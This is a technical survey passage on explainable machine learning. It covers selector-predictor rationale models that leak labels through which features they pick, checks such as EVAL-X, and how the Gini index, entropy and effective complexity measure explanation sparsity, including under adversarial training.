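Training for accuracy favours the code, although its selection never includes the most important switch. The evaluator predicts hardly better from the encoded selection than from no input at all. A length penalty makes this worse, because the code would work as well with a shorter selection of one switch when the output is 1 and none when it is 0. More generally, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under any penalty that rises with length selects at most one feature.

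Jethani and colleagues also found an example in practice. When L2X gave its helper network only one pixel of a handwritten digit, the network classified the ten digits with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels. They had picked the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's. In this case, that seemingly sensible rule chose the selection with the least content.

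An explanation can also omit features that the model uses only to decide which other features to use. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If the level is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to a patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image and pass only that image to the predictor. The type of image then indicates whether the level was abnormal, so troponin never appears in the explanation. On three artificial datasets with a feature of this kind, L2X selected it for only 24% to 62% of inputs.

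### Penalizing what the selection leaves out

Yu and colleagues found signs of a code in beer reviews, where they limited the selector to 20% of the words. It mostly picked colours, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a positive review and "yellow" in a negative one. Most of the reviews began by describing the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a positive rating and others a negative one. Accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text, which suggests that the code fitted the training data better than it fitted new reviews. (Some colours may also be real evidence about a beer's appearance, so this case is less clear-cut than the single pixel.)

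Their remedy adds a third network, which tries to predict the answer from the words left out. The selector pays a penalty unless this complement predictor does worse than the main predictor by a margin h:

max(main predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h, 0)

In the three-switch example, the complement predictor would receive the other two switches. That input would also show which switch was missing, so the complement predictor could use the code as easily as the main predictor. The selector would then incur the penalty.

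The effect is clearest for a selector that Yu and colleagues deliberately made prone to coding by giving it the label a full-text classifier had predicted. They tested it on the appearance sections of reviews and limited its selections to an average of eight words.

| Method | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.1% | – |
| Selector of Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
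| Selector given the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

When the selector was given the predicted label, accuracy barely fell, but the words it left out still contained nearly all the evidence. The complement predictor reduced this leftover evidence and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy using only the remaining words was still 73.6%, far above chance. Two people who read reviews with the rationales blanked out also found some evidence left. They judged 54% of the remaining texts too uninformative to classify, up from 43.5% with the selector of Lei and colleagues.

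### Training the predictor separately

Jethani and colleagues prevent the predictor from learning a code. Their evaluation method, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being masked. These random masks carry no information about the answer, so the evaluator can learn only from the unmasked values. Retraining a network on the selected features, as Carter and colleagues did with their pixel subsets, does not prevent the new network from learning the code.

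The accuracy of L2X's single pixels fell from 96.0% to 11.4% under EVAL-X, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The accuracy of INVASE, another jointly trained method, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks from the start and lets only the selector adapt. Its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 86.7%. On the artificial datasets, REAL-X always selected the feature that determined which others mattered, but on one of them 11% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% for INVASE.

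Two radiologists also ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

EVAL-X is less reliable on very short selections. When each of 784 pixels has an even chance of being kept, nearly every training mask keeps between 350 and 435, so a one-pixel input is very different from the training data. This could explain some of the fall in accuracy, but it can't be the main explanation for L2X, because one pixel doesn't contain enough information to tell ten digits apart. For selections of moderate length, it is harder to tell whether accuracy falls because the selection encodes the label or because the input is unlike the training data.

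The check can also miss codes that use meaningful words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a way to convey a chosen label by selecting words strongly associated with it in the data. The evaluator has learned the same associations, so it recovers the label. On film reviews, ten such words gave 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, too high for the check to flag them. EVAL-X therefore detects arbitrary signals such as pixel positions, but not a selector that predicts the label from the whole text and then selects words typical of that label.

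### Rationales since 2025

The failure persists in recent selector-predictor models. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a beer review for which Lei and colleagues' method selected a single full stop as the reason for a positive rating, though they call the example cherry-picked. They argue that a selector can create such a link between text and rating even in clean data. Full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector happens to pick them more often from positive ones, they predict a positive rating within the selected texts. The predictor learns this, and its feedback encourages the selector to keep picking them that way.

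The supporting experiment used a selector trained only to keep about 10% of the text, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they seemed to contain little sentiment. But the 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests memorization at least as much as a code shared by the selector and predictor. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the fragments contained, because that predictor was not trained on fragments.

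Liu and colleagues add an attacker during training that selects words to push the predictor towards the wrong answer. The predictor learns to give every class equal probability on those words. If full stops have become a sign of a positive rating, the attacker will select them from negative reviews, and the predictor will learn to ignore them. They report better rationales than recent alternatives on six text datasets, and results comparable to or better than those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024.

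The same failures occur when both the selector and the predictor are pretrained language models. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) analyses them and proposes a training framework to address them. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) addresses a related difficulty, which is that the selector learns from the predictor, but the predictor itself needs good selections. In its method, a small model learns from the rationales of a larger one, which improves the small model's accuracy. The paper still says the design guarantees that the model uses the selected features for its prediction, but this guarantee covers only the predictor, not the selector.

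Even a selector that picks real evidence may stop too early. Liu, Deng and colleagues point out in *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) that once a selector has found part of the evidence, the rest adds little mutual information. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "tedious", either word nearly determines the label, so there is little reward for selecting the other. They instead look for words that produce a large internal representation in the network, reasoning that the network can't use inputs whose representation is close to zero.

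Rationales can also be extracted without a trained selector. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) optimizes a mask over the input for the same properties: a selection that is sufficient, comprehensive and made up of a few continuous passages. A fixed classifier can't learn a code from the masks, but the search can still exploit its behaviour on unnatural inputs, as happened in input reduction.

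With large language models, researchers can ask for the passages that support an answer. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested this with GPT-4 and Gemini on five datasets with human-marked evidence, and judged the results promising enough to build applications on. No separate predictor learns from the selections, so the code that Jethani and colleagues describe cannot develop. But the model reads the whole document before it answers, and nothing limits the answer to the quoted passages. Agreement with human-marked evidence therefore shows that the model can find good evidence for an answer, but not that it used that evidence.

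## The Gini index and sparser attributions from adversarial training

Selector-predictor models produce short explanations by forcing the model to predict from a few words. Adversarial training, developed to protect models against deliberately altered inputs, can also concentrate attributions on fewer features, although it doesn't limit how many the model may use. Because hardly any of the attributions are exactly zero, researchers usually measure this concentration with the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth.

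### Six criteria for a measure of sparsity

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) lists six ways a sparsity measure should respond to changes in a vector. Four come from the economist Dalton's work on inequality, and the names retain the analogy with wealth. The table gives an example of each, with the Gini index before and after the change.

| Criterion | Change | Example | Sparsity should | Gini index |
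|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | A large entry gives part of its value to a smaller one | (0,1,3,5) → (0,2,3,4) | fall | 0.47 → 0.36 |
| Scaling | Every entry is multiplied by the same number | (0,1,3,5) → (0,2,6,10) | stay the same | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| Rising Tide | Every entry grows by the same amount | (1,3,5) → (1.5,3.5,5.5) | fall | 0.30 → 0.25 |
| Cloning | The whole vector repeats | (0,1,3,5) → (0,0,1,1,3,3,5,5) | stay the same | 0.47 → 0.47 |
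| Bill Gates | One entry becomes enormous | (0,1,3,5) → (0,1,3,20) | rise | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Babies | Entries of zero join the vector | (0,1,3,5) → (0,0,0,1,3,5) | rise | 0.47 → 0.65 |

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures, and only the Gini index met all six criteria. Hoyer's measure, described below, failed only cloning. Counting the zeros in a vector met two, scaling and babies, while counting the non-zero entries would meet only scaling, because extra zeros don't change that count. Both counts treat an entry of 0.001 like an entry of 0.9, so they fail the Robin Hood criterion and are nearly useless for noisy attributions.

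Two of the failures listed in the comparison contradict the measures' formulas. When the number of entries is fixed, Hoyer's measure rises and falls with a simpler ratio, so both must give the same result on Rising Tide, but only Hoyer's measure is listed as satisfying it. Two measures based on Shannon entropy are listed as meeting none of the criteria, although one of them normalizes the vector first, so scaling cannot affect it. Neither mistake changes the result for the Gini index.

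Hurley and Rickard concede that cloning is debatable for some applications. It suits images, where splitting every pixel into four identical ones should not make a heatmap less sparse. It is less suitable for a written list of reasons, because duplicating four entries gives a person eight to read.

### How the index depends on input size

To compute the Gini index of an attribution vector, take the absolute values of its N entries and sort them from smallest to largest, v₁ to v_N. Then

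G = 1 − 2·Σ (v_k / Σv)·(N − k + ½)/N

The AND/OR model from the first section has the attribution vector (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). In ascending order, the entries are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the formula multiplies them by 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The products sum to 1/3, so G = 1 − 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

Now add a fourth feature that the model ignores, with an attribution of 0. The multipliers become 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8, the products add up to 1/4, and G rises to 0.50. With 97 ignored features it would be 0.98. The model still uses the same three features in the same proportions, so scores from inputs of different sizes are not comparable. (Entropy complexity, another common measure, ignores added zeros.)

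The Gini index, G, depends on the share of features that matter, not their number. If k of N features have equal weight and the rest have none, G is 1 − k/N, the share of features with no weight. An explanation that uses one feature out of ten therefore gets the same score, 0.9, as one that uses ten out of a hundred. The highest possible value is 1 − 1/N, which is about 0.67 for three features.

Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure that meets the Robin Hood, scaling and cloning criteria must also rise when zeros are added to the vector, so a different formula could remove this dependence only by giving up one of those criteria. Take (3,1). By cloning, (3,1,3,1,3,1) is exactly as sparse. Splitting the values of the last copy equally between the matching entries of the other two reverses the Robin Hood change and gives a sparser vector, (4.5,1.5,4.5,1.5,0,0). By scaling, multiplying this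 by 2/3 leaves its sparsity unchanged and gives (3,1,3,1,0,0), which is two copies of (3,1,0) in a different order. So (3,1,0) must count as sparser than (3,1).

Hoyer's measure is

H = (√N − Σv/√(Σv²)) / (√N − 1)

The Hoyer measure equals 1 whenever a single feature has all the weight, regardless of input size. In other cases it depends on the number of features. For the AND/OR vector it is 0.43, but it rises to 0.59 when one ignored feature is added and falls to 0.31 when the vector is repeated.

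All these measures discard the signs and order of the entries, so they don't show whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, or whether the important pixels form an object or are scattered across the image.

### How adversarial training shrinks weak features

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2020), Chalasani, Chen and colleagues applied the Gini index to attribution vectors. Adversarial training replaces each training example with an altered version, chosen to raise the model's loss as much as possible within a limit on the size of the change. They used the ℓ∞ limit, which lets every feature change by up to ε at once.

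Their theory covers models with one layer, such as logistic regression. The model computes a score ⟨w,x⟩ = Σ w_i·x_i, the label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is g(−y⟨w,x⟩) for a function g that never decreases. The most damaging change moves each feature by ε in whichever direction hurts the correct answer. This lowers y⟨w,x⟩ by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, so the loss becomes

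g(ε‖w‖₁ − y⟨w,x⟩)

The Lasso also penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, but adversarial training puts this penalty inside the loss. With a loss such as the logistic, examples that the model already classifies by a wide margin therefore have little effect on the weights.

Which weights shrink depends on how strongly each feature is associated with the label. Chalasani and colleagues shift each feature so that zero lies midway between its averages in the two classes, then define its strength a_i as the average of y·x_i. Suppose a feature is independent of the others within each class, and its weight is not zero. In one training step, the average change in the size of that weight is at most

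s·(a_i·sgn(w_i) − ε)

where s is the average slope of g and sgn(w_i) is the sign of the weight. If two features have strengths of 0.5 and 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the brackets are 0.4 and −0.05 when both weights have the correct sign. The first weight can grow, but the second must shrink on average. With ordinary training, where ε is 0, both would grow from small values. The same bound holds for a weighted average over a group of features, provided that the group is independent of the remaining features within each class.

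This result describes a single average step, not the finished model. A weight of exactly zero behaves differently, because the next step moves it away from zero in proportion to a_i. The weights of weak features may therefore stay close to zero without settling there.

For a one-layer model F with baseline u, Integrated Gradients has a closed form:

attribution of feature i = [F(x) − F(u)]·w_i(x_i − u_i) / Σ w_j(x_j − u_j)

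Each feature's share of the change in output equals its share of the change in score, so a weight near zero produces an attribution near zero. Suppose two features each differ from the baseline by 1. If ordinary training gives them weights of 3 and 1, their shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the Gini index is 0.25. If adversarial training reduces the second weight to 0, the first feature's share becomes 1 and the index rises to 0.5, the maximum for two features.

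Chalasani and colleagues also connect adversarial training to stability, meaning that small changes in the input should not change the explanation much. They add a penalty to the ordinary loss, based on moving the input by up to ε per feature and using Integrated Gradients to attribute the resulting change in loss to the features. The penalty is the largest sum of absolute attributions that any such move can produce. For one-layer models with a convex g, the ordinary loss plus this penalty exactly equals the adversarial loss, because every feature raises the loss under the most damaging change, so the absolute attributions add up to the entire increase. The penalty is only a proxy for stability, since it doesn't directly compare the explanations of two nearby inputs.

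### Gini gains and accuracy losses

Chalasani and colleagues went beyond the theory by training deep networks on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They also trained logistic regressions on two tabular datasets, on edible mushrooms and spam email. They compared adversarial training with ℓ1 regularization, which adds the Lasso's penalty to the ordinary loss. The table shows each method's average increase in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients, relative to an ordinary model, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

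| Dataset | Adversarial training | ℓ1 regularization |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |

They reported increases in the Gini index, rather than its absolute values, because some inputs make any attribution vector fairly sparse. Most of an MNIST image is black, for example, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives those pixels zero attribution for any model. If all the non-zero attributions were equal, an increase of 0.06 on MNIST would mean that about 47 fewer of the 784 pixels had non-zero attributions.

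On the tabular datasets, adversarial training and ℓ1 regularization had similar effects, as the theory suggests, because each weight belongs to one feature and both methods shrink weights. In the deep networks, ℓ1 regularization did little. Setting a weight in a later layer to zero doesn't remove any particular pixel, while adversarial training penalizes the model's sensitivity to pixels. That difference probably explains the results, but the one-layer proof doesn't establish it. Results were similar with DeepSHAP, which approximates SHAP values for neural networks. Adversarial training produced gains of 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.007 and 0.003 for ℓ1 regularization.

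Chalasani and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small or absent, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for Fashion-MNIST. However, the CIFAR-10 model only had to withstand a very small change, of 1 on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

### Extending the theory to deeper networks

Several later papers studied linear regression. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) showed that ℓ∞ adversarial training gives sparse solutions. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) added error bounds for recovering a sparse model and related the method to the square-root Lasso. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024), if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, the estimate of a weight whose true value is zero has a positive probability of being exactly zero in the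 limit.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while ε and the penalty on large weights (known as weight decay) shrink at matching rates. In the limit, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimizes

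average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α·complexity(f)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input features, and complexity measures how large the network's weights must be to represent f. For a linear model, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Lunk and colleagues analyse a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for special loss functions, and their proof covers two classes and one hidden layer.

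The ℓ1 norm appears because the attacker has an ℓ∞ limit. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change instead (an ℓ2 limit), the penalty uses the Euclidean norm, which favours spreading weight out. For two identical features, the weights (1,0) and (½,½) give the same predictions. Both have an ℓ1 norm of 1, so an ℓ∞ limit favours neither, which is the same kind of tie that the Lasso leaves in LIME. Their Euclidean norms are 1 and 0.71, so an ℓ2 limit favours the second.

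The experiments fit this account. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNets, much deeper than the networks in their proof, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gradients' sparsity by Hoyer's measure rose with ε under ℓ∞ training, but neither ℓ2 training nor weight decay raised it. At small ε, accuracy was close to that of ordinary training and the gradients were already sparser. More gradient entries also fell below fixed thresholds, but this is weaker evidence because shrinking every entry equally would have the same effect.

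The ℓ1 norm cannot be the whole explanation either, because halving every entry of a gradient halves its norm but leaves the Gini index unchanged. *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) compared models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. Adversarial training reduced the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient to 2% of its ordinary value and raised the Gini index from 0.54 to 0.93. When the training loss included an extra term that kept the gradient's direction close to that of an ordinary model, the norm stayed at 2% but the Gini index was only 0.69. Accuracy on attacked images was 31.2%, compared with 33.3% for standard adversarial training, so most of the robustness did not require such concentrated gradients.

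Adversarial training does not always make attributions sparser. *Smaller is Better* (2025) tested models that recognize traffic signs, and in one comparison adversarial training made the attributions less sparse for every explanation method. In another part of the paper, stronger adversarial training made them sparser, though pruned networks had even sparser attributions. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compared CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with versions of it trained to resist attacks, and found consistent differences in both the Gini index and entropy.

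### Shorter explanations from a different model

Unlike LIME and input reduction, adversarial training changes the model and keeps the explanation method the same. This avoids discarding small attributions, but the sparser attributions explain only the retrained model, whose predictions differ from the original's. If a bank retrained its loan model to get shorter refusal notices, it could not use them to explain refusals by the old model, and some applicants would get a different decision.

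A developer could instead remove weak features before training. Chalasani and colleagues object that this doesn't protect against attacks and is awkward when only some values of a categorical feature are uninformative. With adversarial training, the developer only has to try several values of ε and check the model's accuracy at each.

Relying on fewer features can make a model more fragile. *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*, by Duan, Chen and colleagues, found that a few features dominate the predictions of adversarially trained models, increasingly so as ε grows. Adding noise to those features or covering them easily misled these models. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, noise on the pixels with the highest attributions caused an error rate of around 70%. Their variant with less concentrated gradients reduced this to around 10%.

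These attacks are evidence that the sparse maps are faithful, because the model does depend heavily on the few pixels the maps highlight. They also show why someone choosing a model might prefer a less sparse explanation. But a model with sparser explanations isn't always more vulnerable. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.53 to 0.67, and the adversarially trained model still withstood noise on its top pixels better than the ordinary model did.

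Chen and colleagues also computed the index after adding up the attributions within square blocks of pixels. The pixel-level index was 0.93 for standard adversarial training and 0.69 for their variant, but the block-level index was 0.57 and 0.53, a much smaller drop. The variant used more pixels, mostly clustered in a few regions. The two explanations might therefore look more alike in a heatmap than the pixel-level index suggests.

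### Why a higher Gini index doesn't mean a more faithful explanation

Because the Gini index depends only on the attribution vector, a wrong explanation can score higher than a correct one. For the model that averages a hundred features, the correct vector has an index of 0, while a vector with all the attribution on one randomly chosen feature has an index of 0.99.

*GANMEX* (2020) compared explanations of why a classifier chose one class over another, treating a higher Gini index as better. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scored about as well as the best methods, but the paper suggests that this was partly because it wrongly hid key features. On MNIST, for example, the zero baseline is black, so black pixels get no credit even if the model relies on them.

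In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured sparsity and faithfulness on the same models. Their faithfulness test, ROAD, removes the top-ranked pixels, fills the gaps with interpolated values and measures the fall in accuracy, so a higher score is better. Each cell in the table shows the result for an ordinary model, then for an adversarially trained one. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

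| Dataset | Gini, plain gradient | ROAD, plain gradient | Gini, Integrated Gradients | ROAD, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The Gini index rose in every case, but changes in faithfulness did not closely match the increases. The largest gain in sparsity, on Fashion-MNIST, came with a slightly lower ROAD score, while Integrated Gradients on ImageNette gained 0.07 on ROAD with hardly any change in sparsity. Because each comparison involves two different models, even the improvements in faithfulness may have causes other than sparsity.

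Accuracy fell by 10.0 points on Fashion-MNIST, 10.4 on CIFAR-10 and 25.5 on ImageNette, much more than Chalasani and colleagues had reported. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues used an ε about 25 times as large as Chalasani and colleagues did, but the Gini index of Integrated Gradients rose by only 0.10, compared with 0.081 in the earlier work. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the achievable gain in sparsity may come at a small ε.

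Adversarial training had mixed effects on the stability of explanations. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images without changing the predictions, the explanations of adversarially trained models changed less than those of ordinary ones. But relative to the change in the model's output, the explanations became less stable on all three datasets. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps recovered some of this stability and kept nearly all the sparsity.

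Bhusal and colleagues then asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Maps from ordinary models averaged 2.08 out of 5 for giving enough information to understand the decision, compared with 2.99 for adversarially trained models and 3.33 for the blurred version. The blurred version's maps were very slightly less sparse than those of standard adversarial training, so sparsity alone cannot explain the ratings. Some students described the maps from standard adversarial training as sharper but incomplete, because they missed structure around the object.

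## Entropy and effective complexity: two measures of explanation size

The Gini index reflects the share of features that matter, so a heatmap can score well while still highlighting hundreds of pixels. Entropy complexity and effective complexity give a number of features instead. Entropy complexity requires only the attribution vector, while effective complexity also requires running the model to find how many of the top-ranked features must keep their values for the prediction to hold.

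### Entropy as a number of features

Bhatt and colleagues first turn the attribution vector into shares. A feature with attribution a_i has the share

p_i = |a_i| / Σ|a_j|

and the complexity of the explanation is the Shannon entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Features with zero attribution add nothing to the sum. H is 0 if one feature has all the weight, and ln k if k features share it equally. For an input with d features, H lies between 0 and ln d (*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, 2026).

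Entropy is easier to interpret as exp(H), the number of equally weighted features that would have the same entropy. An entropy of 3.2, for example, corresponds to about 25 features. The AND/OR vector (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) has an entropy of 0.87, which corresponds to 2.4 features. The equivalent number is below three, even though three features have non-zero attributions, because the first has most of the weight. Adding 0.69 (ln 2) to the entropy doubles the equivalent number.

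### Four of the six sparsity criteria

The table gives the entropy complexity H of the examples that illustrated the six criteria for the Gini index. Low entropy means a sparse vector, so H should fall when a criterion requires sparsity to rise.

| Criterion | Example | Sparsity should | H | exp(H) | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | (0,1,3,5) → (0,2,3,4) | fall | 0.94 → 1.06 | 2.6 → 2.9 | yes |
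| Scaling | (0,1,3,5) → (0,2,6,10) | stay the same | 0.94 → 0.94 | 2.6 → 2.6 | yes |
| Rising Tide | (1,3,5) → (1.5,3.5,5.5) | fall | 0.94 → 0.98 | 2.6 → 2.7 | yes |
| Cloning | (0,1,3,5) → (0,0,1,1,3,3,5,5) | stay the same | 0.94 → 1.63 | 2.6 → 5.1 | no |
| Bill Gates | (0,1,3,5) → (0,1,3,20) | rise | 0.94 → 0.54 | 2.6 → 1.7 | yes |
| Babies | (0,1,3,5) → (0,0,0,1,3,5) | rise | 0.94 → 0.94 | 2.6 → 2.6 | no |

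These results hold for all vectors. Scaling does not change H because the factor cancels in the shares. When a little weight moves from a feature with share p to one with a smaller share q, H increases at the rate ln(p/q), so entropy meets the Robin Hood criterion. Adding the same amount to every entry moves the shares towards equality, which a series of Robin Hood transfers could also do. The Bill Gates criterion follows from Robin Hood and scaling, as Hurley and Rickard proved for any measure.

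Cloning replaces each share p with two shares of p/2. Together they contribute −p ln(p/2), which is p ln 2 more than before, so entropy rises by ln 2. Adding zeros leaves entropy unchanged. Since entropy also meets the Robin Hood and scaling criteria, Hurley and Rickard's proof about added zeros implies that it fails the cloning criterion.

Their negative conclusion about entropy applies to different formulas. The normalized formula squares the entries first. As printed, its value also increases when the weight spreads out, although larger values are supposed to mean greater sparsity.

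Entropy therefore suits written lists of reasons better than the Gini index does, but suits images less well, because splitting every pixel into four identical ones quadruples exp(H).

Some researchers divide H by ln N, where N is the number of features, to get a score between 0 and 1. Adding zeros to the vector lowers this score, unless it is already 0. For the AND/OR vector, the score is 0.79, and adding one ignored feature lowers it to 0.63. The normalized score therefore depends on input size, as the Gini index does, and no longer corresponds directly to a number of features.

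Entropy also depends on what counts as a feature. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that read documents. Methods that remove whole words or image patches produce coarser explanations than gradient methods and so get lower complexity scores. To account for this, the researchers added up all attributions within each word or patch before scoring them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single tokens with explanations made of token interactions or longer spans. Because the methods return lists of different lengths, the paper first cuts the lists for each input to the same length. This makes the comparison fairer, but the entropy of a list cut to k entries cannot exceed ln k, however much weight the cut removed.

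### Combining explanations to make them simpler

Bhatt and colleagues also used entropy as a target. The obvious way to combine several methods' explanations of the same prediction is to average their attribution vectors. They proved that the average is typically no further from the ideal explanation than the individual methods are on average. But averaging can make an explanation more complex. The vectors (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have entropy 0, while their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has entropy ln 2, the maximum for two features.

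They therefore proposed two ways to combine explanations without exceeding the complexity of the simplest one:

- The gradient-descent style method starts from each explanation and moves one feature at a time towards the average, making a move only if it lowers the entropy. It also walks from the average towards each explanation in the same way, then keeps the simplest result.
- The region-shrinking method takes pairs of explanations, finds the point of lowest entropy on the line between them, and repeats this with the resulting explanations.

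Bhatt and colleagues demonstrated both methods on one handwritten digit from MNIST. The simplest single explanation, from DeepLIFT, had a complexity of 3.688, equivalent to about 40 equally weighted pixels. The gradient-descent style method reduced this to 3.575 (36 pixels), and region shrinking reduced it to 3.208 (25 pixels). Region shrinking therefore lowered the equivalent pixel count by more than a third, although Bhatt and colleagues describe the reductions as slight.

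That reduction depended on the signs of the attributions. Suppose two explanations have no negative entries, and their shares are p and q. Any point between them has shares λp + (1 − λ)q for some λ between 0 and 1. Entropy is concave, so

H(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≥ λH(p) + (1 − λ)H(q)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two original entropies, so it can't be lower than the smaller of them. The minimum is therefore always at an endpoint, which means the simplest combination is just one of the original explanations. The same argument works when some entries are negative, if every feature has the same sign in both explanations.

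A weighted average of two explanations can be simpler than both only if they give some feature opposite signs. For example, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.2) both have an entropy of 0.50, but their average, (0.8, 0), has an entropy of 0. On the MNIST digit, region shrinking must have benefited from pixels that one method counted for the prediction and another counted against it. Dropping such a pixel is reasonable if both attributions were noise, but it hides a real effect if one method was right.

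The gradient-descent style method can also lower entropy when all the signs agree, because it changes each feature separately, so its result need not lie on the line between the explanations. From (6, 3, 1) and (6, 1, 3), whose average is (6, 2, 2), it can reach (6, 2, 1), which is simpler than either original. But the entries add up to 9 instead of 10, so a tenth of the credit is lost. Bhatt and colleagues did not report the faithfulness of the simplified digit explanations, and they left optimizing several criteria at once to future work.

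Another of their methods averages the Shapley values of similar inputs so that explanations change less from one input to the next, which they did on all three tabular datasets tested. On hospital records, however, average complexity rose from 2.33 to 2.61, the equivalent of going from roughly 10 equally weighted features to 14.

### A perfect score for an arbitrary pixel

Bhatt and colleagues point out that an explanation of an image has the lowest possible complexity when all the attribution is on a single pixel. It can be any pixel, so a method that always highlights the top left one gets a perfect 0 for every image and every model, without running the model. As with the Gini index, the correct explanation of the model that averages a hundred features gets the worst possible score (ln 100, or 4.6), while a vector with all its weight on one feature gets the best.

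Less extreme cases occur in practice. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI in Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2025) shows two explanations of an aerial image labelled forest, a class that covers nearly the whole picture. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, concentrated the attribution on a small area and got the higher sparsity score (a Gini index of 0.47). The paper concludes that complexity measures can underrate good explanations when the relevant region is large. The concentrated map could still be correct if the classifier recognized the forest from one patch, but checking this requires running the model.

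### Counting the features that must stay fixed

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez provide such a test with effective complexity. They rank the features by the absolute size of their attributions, hold the top k at their actual values and let the others vary. Effective complexity is the smallest k for which

average of l(f(x), f(x′)) < ε

Here x′ is an input that matches x on the top k features, l measures the error, for instance as a squared difference, and ε is the tolerance. The other features can vary independently of the fixed ones if the explanation is meant to describe the model, or in line with them if it is meant to describe the data. This definition doesn't need a fixed baseline, although Saifullah and colleagues' implementation uses one.

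In the AND/OR model, suppose each free feature is equally likely to be on or off, and l is 1 if the output changes and 0 otherwise. The average error is 0.25 when only feature 1 is fixed, and 0 when features 1 and 2 are both fixed. With a tolerance of 0.1, effective complexity is therefore 2. The same explanation has three non-zero attributions and an entropy equivalent to 2.4 features.

In this example, the two top-ranked features form a minimal sufficient subset, but that isn't guaranteed. Effective complexity follows the explanation's ranking, so it is higher when an irrelevant feature is ranked near the top. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), an explanation that ranks feature 2 first has an effective complexity of 2, even though feature 1 alone guarantees the output. The measure thus depends on both the number of features the model needs and the quality of the ranking, and Saifullah and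 colleagues list it with the faithfulness measures.

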